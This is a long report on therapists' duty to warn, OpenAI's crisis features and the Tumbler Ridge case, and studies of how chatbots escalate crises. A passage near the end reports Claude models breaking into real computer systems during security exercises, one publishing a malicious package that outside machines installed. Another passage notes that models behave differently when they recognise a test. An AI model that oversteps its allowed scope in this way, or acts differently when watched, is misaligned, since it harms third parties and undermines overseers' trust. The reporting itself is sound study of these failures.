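Suppose a man in therapy after losing his job says, at the end of an angry session, that his former manager is going to pay for it. The therapist first has to assess the danger by asking what he means, whether he has a plan and whether he owns a weapon, and by considering whether he has hurt anyone before. Most states with a mandatory duty require an imminent threat to an identifiable victim. The manager is identifiable, but commentators have taken "imminent" to mean anything from a few days to several months. Johnson and colleagues report advice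 to focus instead on whether the patient could carry out the threat, what has provoked him to violence before, and what might prevent an attack.

She then consults a colleague, leaving out the patient's name, and asks a lawyer if she is unsure of her state's law. The colleague's opinion shows how another professional would act on the same facts, which a court would want to know if it had to judge her.

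If the man was angry but has no plan, she can start with less intrusive measures, such as seeing him twice a week, agreeing with him on whom to call when he feels close to losing control, and asking him to let his brother look after his gun. Johnson and colleagues recommend that a therapist tell the patient she is considering a warning and discuss with him whether he meant the threat. In a study they cite, therapists who discussed the warning with the patient beforehand reported that it helped the relationship or made no difference, while those who did not reported that it damaged the relationship. The therapists were judging their own relationships, and may have found it easier to raise the subject with calmer patients. The advice is still sensible unless the conversation would increase the danger or the patient has broken off contact.

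If he now says he has bought ammunition and knows when the manager leaves work, she has to disclose enough to protect the manager. She might tell the manager and the police who made the threat, what he said and when, and that he has a gun. She doesn't tell them about his marriage or diagnosis, which would not help them. Data from San Francisco suggest that many therapists use involuntary commitment, although California law calls for warning the victim and the police. They may think commitment protects people better, but it is also much harder on the patient.

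Finally, she records what she asked, what he answered, whom she consulted, and why she rejected other measures. If she judged wrongly, a court can use the record to assess her decision based on what she knew at the time. Her supervisor or the next clinician can also start from it if the man gets worse.

### Whether a duty to warn can cost lives

The main evidence that such laws can backfire comes from *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), which found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by about 5%. States adopted different rules in different years, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates where the rule changed with changes elsewhere. His fixed-effects model controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

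Edwards proposed that patients who fear exposure avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. An abstract of his January 2010 draft also suggested that therapists have an incentive not to see the most dangerous patients. A blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), reprints that abstract. The 9% in its title is larger than the published figure, so the estimate apparently shrank before publication.

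There are good reasons to doubt even the smaller figure. The model cannot separate the effect of a new law from a local rise in violence at the same time, and a notorious killing might lead a legislature to act just when violence was rising. Researchers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty, and reclassifying several states could change the result.

The mechanism also requires people to respond to the law. Johnson and colleagues cite research from the first twenty years after Tarasoff in which many therapists knew of the case but misunderstood what their own state required. Patients presumably knew less. If neither group could tell a mandatory state from a permissive one, the difference probably didn't change their behaviour much, although a general fear of exposure could still have kept patients away.

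The effect is also surprisingly large. If people who would otherwise be in treatment commit one homicide in ten, the laws would have to increase killings by this group by half to raise the overall rate by 5%. The study is a serious reason to consider the people a duty drives away from treatment, but not a reliable estimate of the deaths it causes. The Supreme Court of California had treated the harm from warnings as conjectural, and Edwards at least showed how to look for it.

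### ChatGPT's trusted contact

OpenAI has tried to get users' consent in advance for alerting someone if they are suicidal. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult name one other adult whom the company may alert. The contact has to accept an invitation within a week. The feature covers only personal accounts, not those that an employer or university provides.

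Software monitors conversations for signs of serious danger from self-harm. If it finds them, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact first, and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets an email, a text message or a notification in the app. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour but does not promise to.

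The trusted contact receives little information and does not see the conversation. The example message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It also gives advice on how to help and warns that the system may have misread the user's feelings.

In several ways this resembles the clinician's practice. The user consents when she is well, a person checks what the software flags, the user is told about the alert before anyone else, and the contact learns only what he needs to know. But the contact is not a clinician, and OpenAI tells him that he is not responsible for keeping the user safe. That is fair to him, but it means nobody has accepted responsibility for her safety. If he is asleep when the alert arrives, she may get no more help than if she had named nobody. OpenAI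 therefore warns users not to rely on the feature alone.

ChatGPT's feature for people in crisis can't help anyone who doesn't know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that the journalist Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other users had never received a message about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When Chatterjee asked the chatbot about the feature in voice mode, it said she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after she insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

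Only a few people ran this test, but it identified a fault that is easy to fix. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. People in peer support groups had told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to name someone in advance, while they could think clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought someone who was very upset might find them harder to follow.

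Better publicity would not persuade everyone to name a contact. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and may not want to name anyone. Sophie Rottenberg might well have refused, since she had confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, according to NPR. A clinician can spend a session helping a patient work out whom she could bear to tell. ChatGPT could ask similar questions before sending a user to a settings menu, which can't ask them itself.

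For users under 18, a parent can instead link an account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software and human reviewers look for acute distress and may alert the parent without revealing the conversation. An alert helps if the parent is supportive, but it can make matters worse if the parent is causing the distress. Alerting an adult's trusted contact carries the same risk if the contact turns out to be an abusive partner, although the adult chose the contact and can remove him.

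### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

When a user threatens other people, OpenAI may tell the police without asking that user. Its handling of one such case caused public controversy. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, most of them children at her former school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, summarised Wall Street Journal reporting that the messages included references to gun violence. Tech Newsday's *Canada 'disappointed' as OpenAI fails to offer new safety protocols* reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to contact the Royal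 Canadian Mounted Police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police until after the shooting.

OpenAI's threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. British Columbia gives a different account in its September 2026 suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report on the suit, says the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

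Both accounts agree that the company saw the messages, so detection did not fail. Neither account describes any step between a ban and a call to the police, whereas a therapist would have had several. The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor the account, and it did not bring in anyone else. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company found only after the police had named her. A therapist who ends treatment is normally expected to suggest another provider, and would have particular reason to do so with a teenager who talked about violence.

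After the shooting, OpenAI announced several changes. O'Leary wrote that its referral criteria had become more flexible, because a user may be about to act without having discussed a target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. O'Leary said that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account banned in June 2025.

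This standard is broader than many state laws for therapists, which require an identifiable victim. O'Leary also wrote that work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a chance to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A clinic that changed its rule on threats could review its recent cases in the same way, but a company can do this much faster because it can search its accounts with software.

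Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). But in October the company went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. It also tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of them, which should let outsiders assess how clear the signs were.

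OpenAI now reports more users to the police, or at least discloses more about doing so. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the figure of over 200 referrals. Among 900 million users, 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million people. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too few or too many without knowing how many cases its reviewers examined and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which would be most useful if it included this information.

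IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police checked that she was safe and learned that he had been harassing her directly. They arrested him in May, and he later pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The target and timing were explicit, so OpenAI would probably have reported him even under the older threshold. Police received two months of his messages, far more than a therapist would normally include in a warning. They did not receive ChatGPT's replies, which might have shown whether it encouraged him or calmed him down.

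### What the law requires of chatbots

According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent in June 2025, and its silence would also have been legal in the United States. Canadian ministers told the company in February 2026 to improve its safety measures quickly or face legislation (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures*, 2026). In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the government to include chatbots in a planned online harms law.

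The American states that acted first concentrated on suicide. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue. As enacted, it also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued.

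Both laws apply to companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, but not to customer service bots. Neither requires the operator to tell a relative, a clinician or the police, or to find out whether the user reached the crisis service. An operator can comply by showing a phone number, the weakest of the four ways to connect a user to a person. California's annual count will show how often operators showed the number, but not whether it helped anyone. Because both requirements concern self-harm, neither would have applied to a user who threatened only other people.

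### Whether AI companies should have a similar duty

The case for a duty rests on what the company knows. Once a dozen employees have read someone's messages and discussed calling the police, their employer is already involved. It may be the only party that knows of the danger, as it was for Rottenberg. Without a duty, each company sets its own threshold for reporting in private, and may weigh the risk to a stranger against its own reputation. A law could set one threshold for all companies and protect those that report someone in good faith but turn out to be wrong.

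An AI company, however, has no treating relationship with its users. The Supreme Court of California based the duty on that relationship and declined to decide whether foreseeing the harm would be enough by itself. A therapist has met the patient, knows his history, and can ask him what he meant. A reviewer at an AI company usually has only text, which may come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone testing the system. Reviewers also don't belong to a profession whose ordinary skill could serve as the standard, though one could develop if companies published their criteria and results.

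Disclosure can still do harm without a clinical relationship. Users may confide in a chatbot because they think nobody will know, and the law protects them less than it protects patients. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law against disclosing electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. If Edwards is right that the fear of exposure drives patients away from therapy, the same fear could drive dangerous users to a system that nobody monitors, such as a model running on their own computer.

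An AI company has so many users that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Danger is so rare among those users that even accurate software raises mostly false alarms, and a company with a legal duty would be tempted to pass doubtful cases on to the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that is campaigning on the case, reports that OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that unannounced police visits could distress a young person. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound, and it applies most to people who are suicidal rather than violent. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police automatically.

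A therapist normally knows her patient's name and address, but an AI company may have only a user's email address, and a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. If the company reports a user to the police, they may go to the wrong house or be unable to find anyone. Companies could require all users to prove their identity, but that would take anonymity away from hundreds of millions of people to identify a few.

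Surveillance is the hardest problem, because it depends on how the law defines the duty. The Tarasoff duty covers dangers a therapist recognised and those she should have recognised. The same duty would encourage an AI company to search every conversation as thoroughly as it can. A duty limited to dangers the company recognised would avoid that, but would give companies a reason not to look. OpenAI already monitors conversations, so the narrower duty would add little surveillance at OpenAI, but a competitor could escape the duty by switching off its monitoring.

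A workable compromise would require large providers to monitor for a short list of serious dangers, and to report a user only when trained reviewers have checked what the software found and concluded that the user poses a serious threat to someone else. Providers would need legal protection for honest mistakes, whether they reported a harmless user or missed a dangerous one. They would also have to publish how many cases they reviewed, how many they reported, and how often the police found a real threat. For suicide, the evidence on forced interventions favours contacting someone the user has chosen or a clinician who knows them, with emergency services reserved for immediate danger.

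Even this rule would not have guaranteed a report in June 2025. By OpenAI's account, its reviewers read the messages and concluded that they fell below the company's threshold. A legal duty would have changed the outcome only if it had set a lower threshold or let the employees who wanted to call the police do so without their managers' approval.

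## How well current AI systems escalate

A rule about when a chatbot should bring in a human is only useful if the model detects danger and then acts on it. Researchers can't test this by leaving people in crisis with a chatbot, so they mostly use written cases.

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed of these tests. It tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also set about ten criteria for a good reply in each conversation and weighted each criterion from 1 to 20. A panel of three AI models judges whether a reply meets each criterion, by majority vote. On 75 sample conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians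 more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.73 against 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A model's score is the share of the criteria's total weight that it earns. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. The clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%, which shows the criteria can be met but isn't a fair human baseline, because the clinicians, unlike the models, had the criteria in front of them. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

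### Recognising a crisis and missing a step

Suppose the student's message about vomiting were one of the conversations, and the reply were scored on three criteria: recognising a possible eating disorder (12 points), telling her to see a doctor within days (18), and suggesting something to get her through the evening (10). A reply that meets only the first and third scores 22 of 40 points, or 55%. It also counts towards what Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap, the share of conversations in which a model meets every criterion for recognising the crisis but misses at least one for directing the user to help.

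Across all 25 models the gap was 35.3%. It was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

Most of the conversations that missed a specified step still offered some help. In a random sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% contained some encouragement to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone the user trusts, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. But 18% contained no such encouragement in the final reply, and 5.5% contained none at any point. An AI model did the first coding, and a researcher independently coded 20 of the conversations as a check. If the sample is typical, then in about 2% of all the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, the model never suggested contacting a human. In most of the failures, the model gave vague or incomplete advice, such as "consider talking to a professional" where the clinician wanted a particular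 service.

The gap also covers only the conversations in which a model fully recognised the problem, about 68%. Across all conversations, models met every criterion on both recognition and resources about 44% of the time. Some apparent failures of recognition may be harmless, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the problem or can simply act on it.

Human clinicians also sometimes notice trouble and carry on as before, as some therapists did in the case notes that Hatfield and colleagues reviewed. The rates can't be compared directly, because the notes may omit what the therapist did. The reasons probably differ too. A therapist may doubt an alert or not know what to change, whereas the models in this test had already identified the distress and could have named a service in one sentence. But a therapist can usually correct the mistake when she sees her patient the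 next week, while a chatbot's user may never come back.

### Avoiding harm and offering help

The models did best on criteria that they could meet by holding back, and much worse on those that required them to do something.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
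| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give the right resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that calm the user (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

A test that checked only for harmful replies would have found almost nothing wrong with the median model. The models also did no better when the danger was more pressing, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when she was already acting on it.

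Rein and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell what was missing. They showed 22 models their own reply beside a clinician's reply that met a criterion the model had failed, and asked which was better. For 85% of the weight of the missed criteria, the model did not prefer the clinician's reply, but could identify it as the one that met the criterion once told what the criterion was. When the missing item was a resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39% of their explanations. Style explains part of this, because the models preferred a reply that met the criterion more often when another model wrote it than when a clinician did (34% against 10%). Still, the models mostly failed because they judged replies by a different standard, and seldom because they could not apply the criterion. An added safety layer can supply a step that the model would leave out.

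Claude Fable 5 failed in 7.5% of attempts by returning an empty final reply. This happened in 34.2% of attempts where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% where the user was planning suicide, apparently because a filter was reacting to hostile language rather than danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they accessed the model, so users of Anthropic's own app may never have encountered it. A benchmark that counts refusals as safe would have given these empty replies the highest score.

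### How far to trust the scores

Conversations with several user messages scored lower than single exchanges, at 68.5% against 74.2%. The longer cases may have been harder or had more demanding criteria, so the gap does not establish that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The judges also counted only the final reply, and in 21% of the longer conversations in the coded sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline message by message but gave up because their clinicians hardly agreed on which individual replies were safe.

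Nearly all of these longer conversations have just three user messages, all fixed in advance. If a model asks the user whether she is safe, the script continues as though it had not asked. Asking before escalating was the best policy in several of the threshold calculations, but a fixed script can't show the benefit of asking. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, people deliberately tried to lead a small Google model astray, and 18 of the attempts succeeded. This suggests that long conversations carry their own risks, though ordinary users don't try to mislead the model.

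An AI model drafted most of the criteria. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added many criteria of their own, so the final set is largely their work, but the drafts included a criterion about disclaimers for every conversation. This partly explains the very low score for disclaimers. Removing those criteria would raise any model's total by less than four points.

Longer replies also score higher, since they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan needs some length. The recognition-action gap hardly depends on length, at 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest. The test does not account for the possibility that a person in crisis might not read 747 words.

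Meta's models took the first three places, and Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in 2025. One of the judges is also a Meta model, but the ranking does not seem to depend on favouritism by the judges. A panel with entirely different judges put the same five models on top in the same order. More fundamentally, the score may not measure good care, because it is only weakly related to whether clinicians said they would send a reply. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and replies they would not send met 58.2%.

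Most of the models that Rein and colleagues tested are no longer their makers' best. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, among others. By December 2026, these companies had released GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder. The newer models may not escalate better. Muse Spark 1.3 scored below Muse Spark 1.2, and Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on the conversations that both answered.

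### When the user does not say what is wrong

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), a study in JMIR Mental Health, tested five older models on a simpler task. Each model answered about 2,000 single messages from public mental health datasets, with no earlier conversation. Another AI judge rated every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Released | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
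|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 0.51% | 1.92% |

Newer models have superseded all five models. The overall rates look reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages did not describe a crisis. On messages about self-harm, Grok 4 Fast gave a harmful reply more than one time in six, often a brief caution followed by the instructions the user had asked for. The smaller differences between models mean little because the judge came within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the human raters themselves.

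GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the five models tested. It doesn't appear to have favoured itself, since it gave its own replies the lowest average score. It also provided an unusually clear example of recognising a risk without acting on it. One user asked whether it was possible to hurt oneself without feeling pain. GPT-4o mini labelled the message as self-harm when classifying it, but when replying, it listed possible explanations as if this were a biology question. All five models had trouble with indirect requests like this one, where a person in danger asks for information without mentioning their state of mind.

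### Missed emergencies at ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

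The chatbot under-triaged 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), always by recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed no doctor. All the missed emergencies involved either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, it sometimes noted an early sign of failing breathing but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed none in a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

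The results for suicidal users were even less consistent. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with the American crisis line's number. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. It appeared in only four of 14 further cases, which were based on five other scenarios. It was more likely to appear when the patient had no method in mind than when he had one, even though having a method in mind indicates higher risk.

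Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 52% depends heavily on how the test was run. The original instructions made the chatbot answer with a letter and forbade it to ask questions. The team gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions. When the patient wrote in everyday language, they under-triaged 50% of the time if they answered freely and 21% if they had to pick a letter.

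The 50% figure understates how good the free answers were. Every answer counted as a miss recommended same-day care, and many told the patient to check something first and go to the emergency department if the result was bad. The judges had to reduce each of these answers to a single letter, and chose the one for care in 24 to 48 hours. In conversation, such an answer would be reasonable as a first reply, provided that the patient did the check and the chatbot responded to the result. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

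The 52% comes from two conditions and one way of asking, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The criticism applies less to the banner, which either appears or does not, although the exam-like instructions may have affected that too. ChatGPT Health may have changed since the test, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia.

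### Chatbots that escalate too much

With psychiatric cases, by contrast, chatbots usually err by overstating urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each model in March 2026 on 112 cases, each with all the relevant facts in one long message. The models rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, always by one level. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models overstated the urgency of about half the routine cases and of 80% of those that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also disagreed about many of the cases of intermediate urgency, which explains some of the errors but not why nearly all of them were too urgent.

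Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more, as the threshold rule predicts. The models ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in their cutoffs between levels. This is encouraging because developers can adjust cutoffs more easily than they can teach a model to judge urgency. When the researchers adjusted each model's cutoffs, accuracy improved without an increase in missed emergencies, but the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

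The models reported "high" confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A rule to escalate whenever a model reported low confidence would therefore not have caught those emergencies.

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since replaced them. The newer model caught more emergencies than the older one in two of the four same-family pairs, fewer in one and the same share in one. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant.

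AI systems can also escalate too little. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In that study, ChatGPT-5.5 was too cautious in 5.3% of responses and not cautious enough in 4.7%, while Grok 4.1 was too cautious in 7.3% and not cautious enough in 13.3%. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, under-triage was more common than over-triage, and even the best of three chatbots gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases. How urgently a model responds evidently depends on the illness and the wording as well as on the model, so a developer who tests a system in one field can't assume that its escalation threshold suits another.

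DistressBench can hardly detect over-escalation, because all of its users are in distress and almost every conversation is scored partly on whether the model offers resources. A model that recommended a crisis line to everyone, even people asking about recipes, would lose few points or none. A better test would include ordinary conversations, such as one in which a man complains that a deadline is killing him, and deduct points for needless referrals.

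### Whether the user gets help

A simulated user can't call a crisis line, so these tests measure whether the AI offers help, not what happens afterward. Real users may not follow a tool's urgent advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study by Judson and colleagues in which 53% of the patients whom an AI tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere, and others may have been right to stay at home.

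The people at greatest risk may be the least willing to take such advice. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The more severe their problems, the less they wanted the AI to escalate in a crisis. Most were already in treatment, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden anyone. A reply that names the correct crisis line could get full marks for resources and still fail to help such a person. Varadarajan and colleagues add that nobody has shown that a good score on any of these clinical evaluations predicts safety or better outcomes for high-risk users.

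A test also has to let the user's account change during the conversation. *CARE-Bench* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show whether a system revises its advice as a patient discloses more. Unlike a fixed script, an AI model playing the user can react to what the chatbot says. *VERA-MH* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots handle suicidal thoughts, uses such simulated conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checked an earlier version of the benchmark and found that its automatic scores agreed well with clinicians' judgements, but that the realism of the simulated users was mixed.

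### Whether models know that it is a test

Fraile Navarro and colleagues mention in passing that language models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Many escalation tests are easy to recognise. The messages in the psychiatric study had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact a clinician would need, but a frightened person is unlikely to write such a long and complete message. Requiring the model to choose one of four letters is another sign that it is being tested.

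If a model responds more cautiously to conversations that look like tests, its results will understate how often it misses real danger and overstate how often it escalates needlessly. Keeping cases secret, as Rein and colleagues do with half of theirs, helps to detect models that have trained on the published cases, but unseen cases can still be recognisable as tests by their style. Developers could check whether test results match real use by applying the same criteria to a sample of real conversations, with users' consent and names removed. If a model named a suitable service for 70% of the simulated users but only 50% of comparable real ones, the test would be overstating its performance, whatever the reason.

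## Training an AI to escalate well

In the DistressBench conversations, models often recognised a crisis but left out a step they could have taken. A developer can try to correct this by rewriting the model's instructions, adding software around the model, or retraining it. Instructions are the easiest to change, and a clinician can read them and raise objections.

### Written limits and a way out

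Suppose a university clinic runs an AI system for anxious students. The clinic might instruct it to help with anxiety, give no advice about food, and alert the clinician on duty if a student mentions vomiting, fasting or fainting. Models don't follow such instructions reliably. Areias and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate even though system prompts encouraged appropriate responses to suicide risk. The models had mostly failed to take the earlier conversation into account, so they underestimated the danger.

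A case outside health care shows what can happen when the limits are missing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were not told which systems were off limits. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside machines installed it. Early in its written reasoning, the model had described doing this on the real internet as an unacceptable attack, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated.

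Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the same model the evidence from that run, one piece at a time. The copies took 79% of it as a sign of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions during the exercise. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but discounted it while pursuing the task, much as the trainee attributed the skipped lunch to nerves. Asking the people running the exercise would have settled the matter. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, the company had concluded that the models were also reckless and biased in their reasoning.

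Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A limit stated at the start of a long conversation may therefore have little effect by the time it matters. The clinic's software could repeat the rule about food whenever a student mentions eating.

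A model also needs an alternative to continuing. In replays of another incident, Anthropic gave a research model a command for ending the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model always used the command within four turns of losing its intended target. When the replay started later, while the model was already working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The command appears to work best before the model has found a reason to continue.

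### A safety layer around the model

Areias and colleagues built a safety layer that works with different chatbots without changes to their models. A small classifier reads each message with the conversation so far and flags possible danger to the user or others. A second model then reasons about each flagged message to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms the danger, the safety layer gives the chatbot a written protocol for its reply, based on clinical guidelines and tools such as a standard suicide-risk questionnaire.

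If a student writes that she could kill her flatmate for leaving dishes in the sink, the classifier might flag the message, and the second model should clear it. If she writes that she has been saving up tablets, the protocol should have the chatbot ask about her intentions and offer a suitable crisis service.

The team tested the layer with two models, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, in conversations with simulated patients whose profiles came from real posts about mental health. At the first confirmed danger, the team split each conversation into two versions, one with the protocol and one without, so both had the same history. Five psychologists rated the replies without knowing that there were two versions. The table gives the estimated share of each kind of response.

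| Response to danger | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with layer | Qwen alone | Qwen with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Under-escalation | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Over-escalation | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No escalation | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The weaker model gained most and ended up level with the stronger one, which suggests that a good protocol can make up for a model's shortcomings. The increases in over-escalation were too small to distinguish from chance. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true figure behind the 88.5% could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The psychologists agreed only moderately about which escalations were appropriate (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Simulated patients may also be more consistent than people in a real crisis. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital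 health company.

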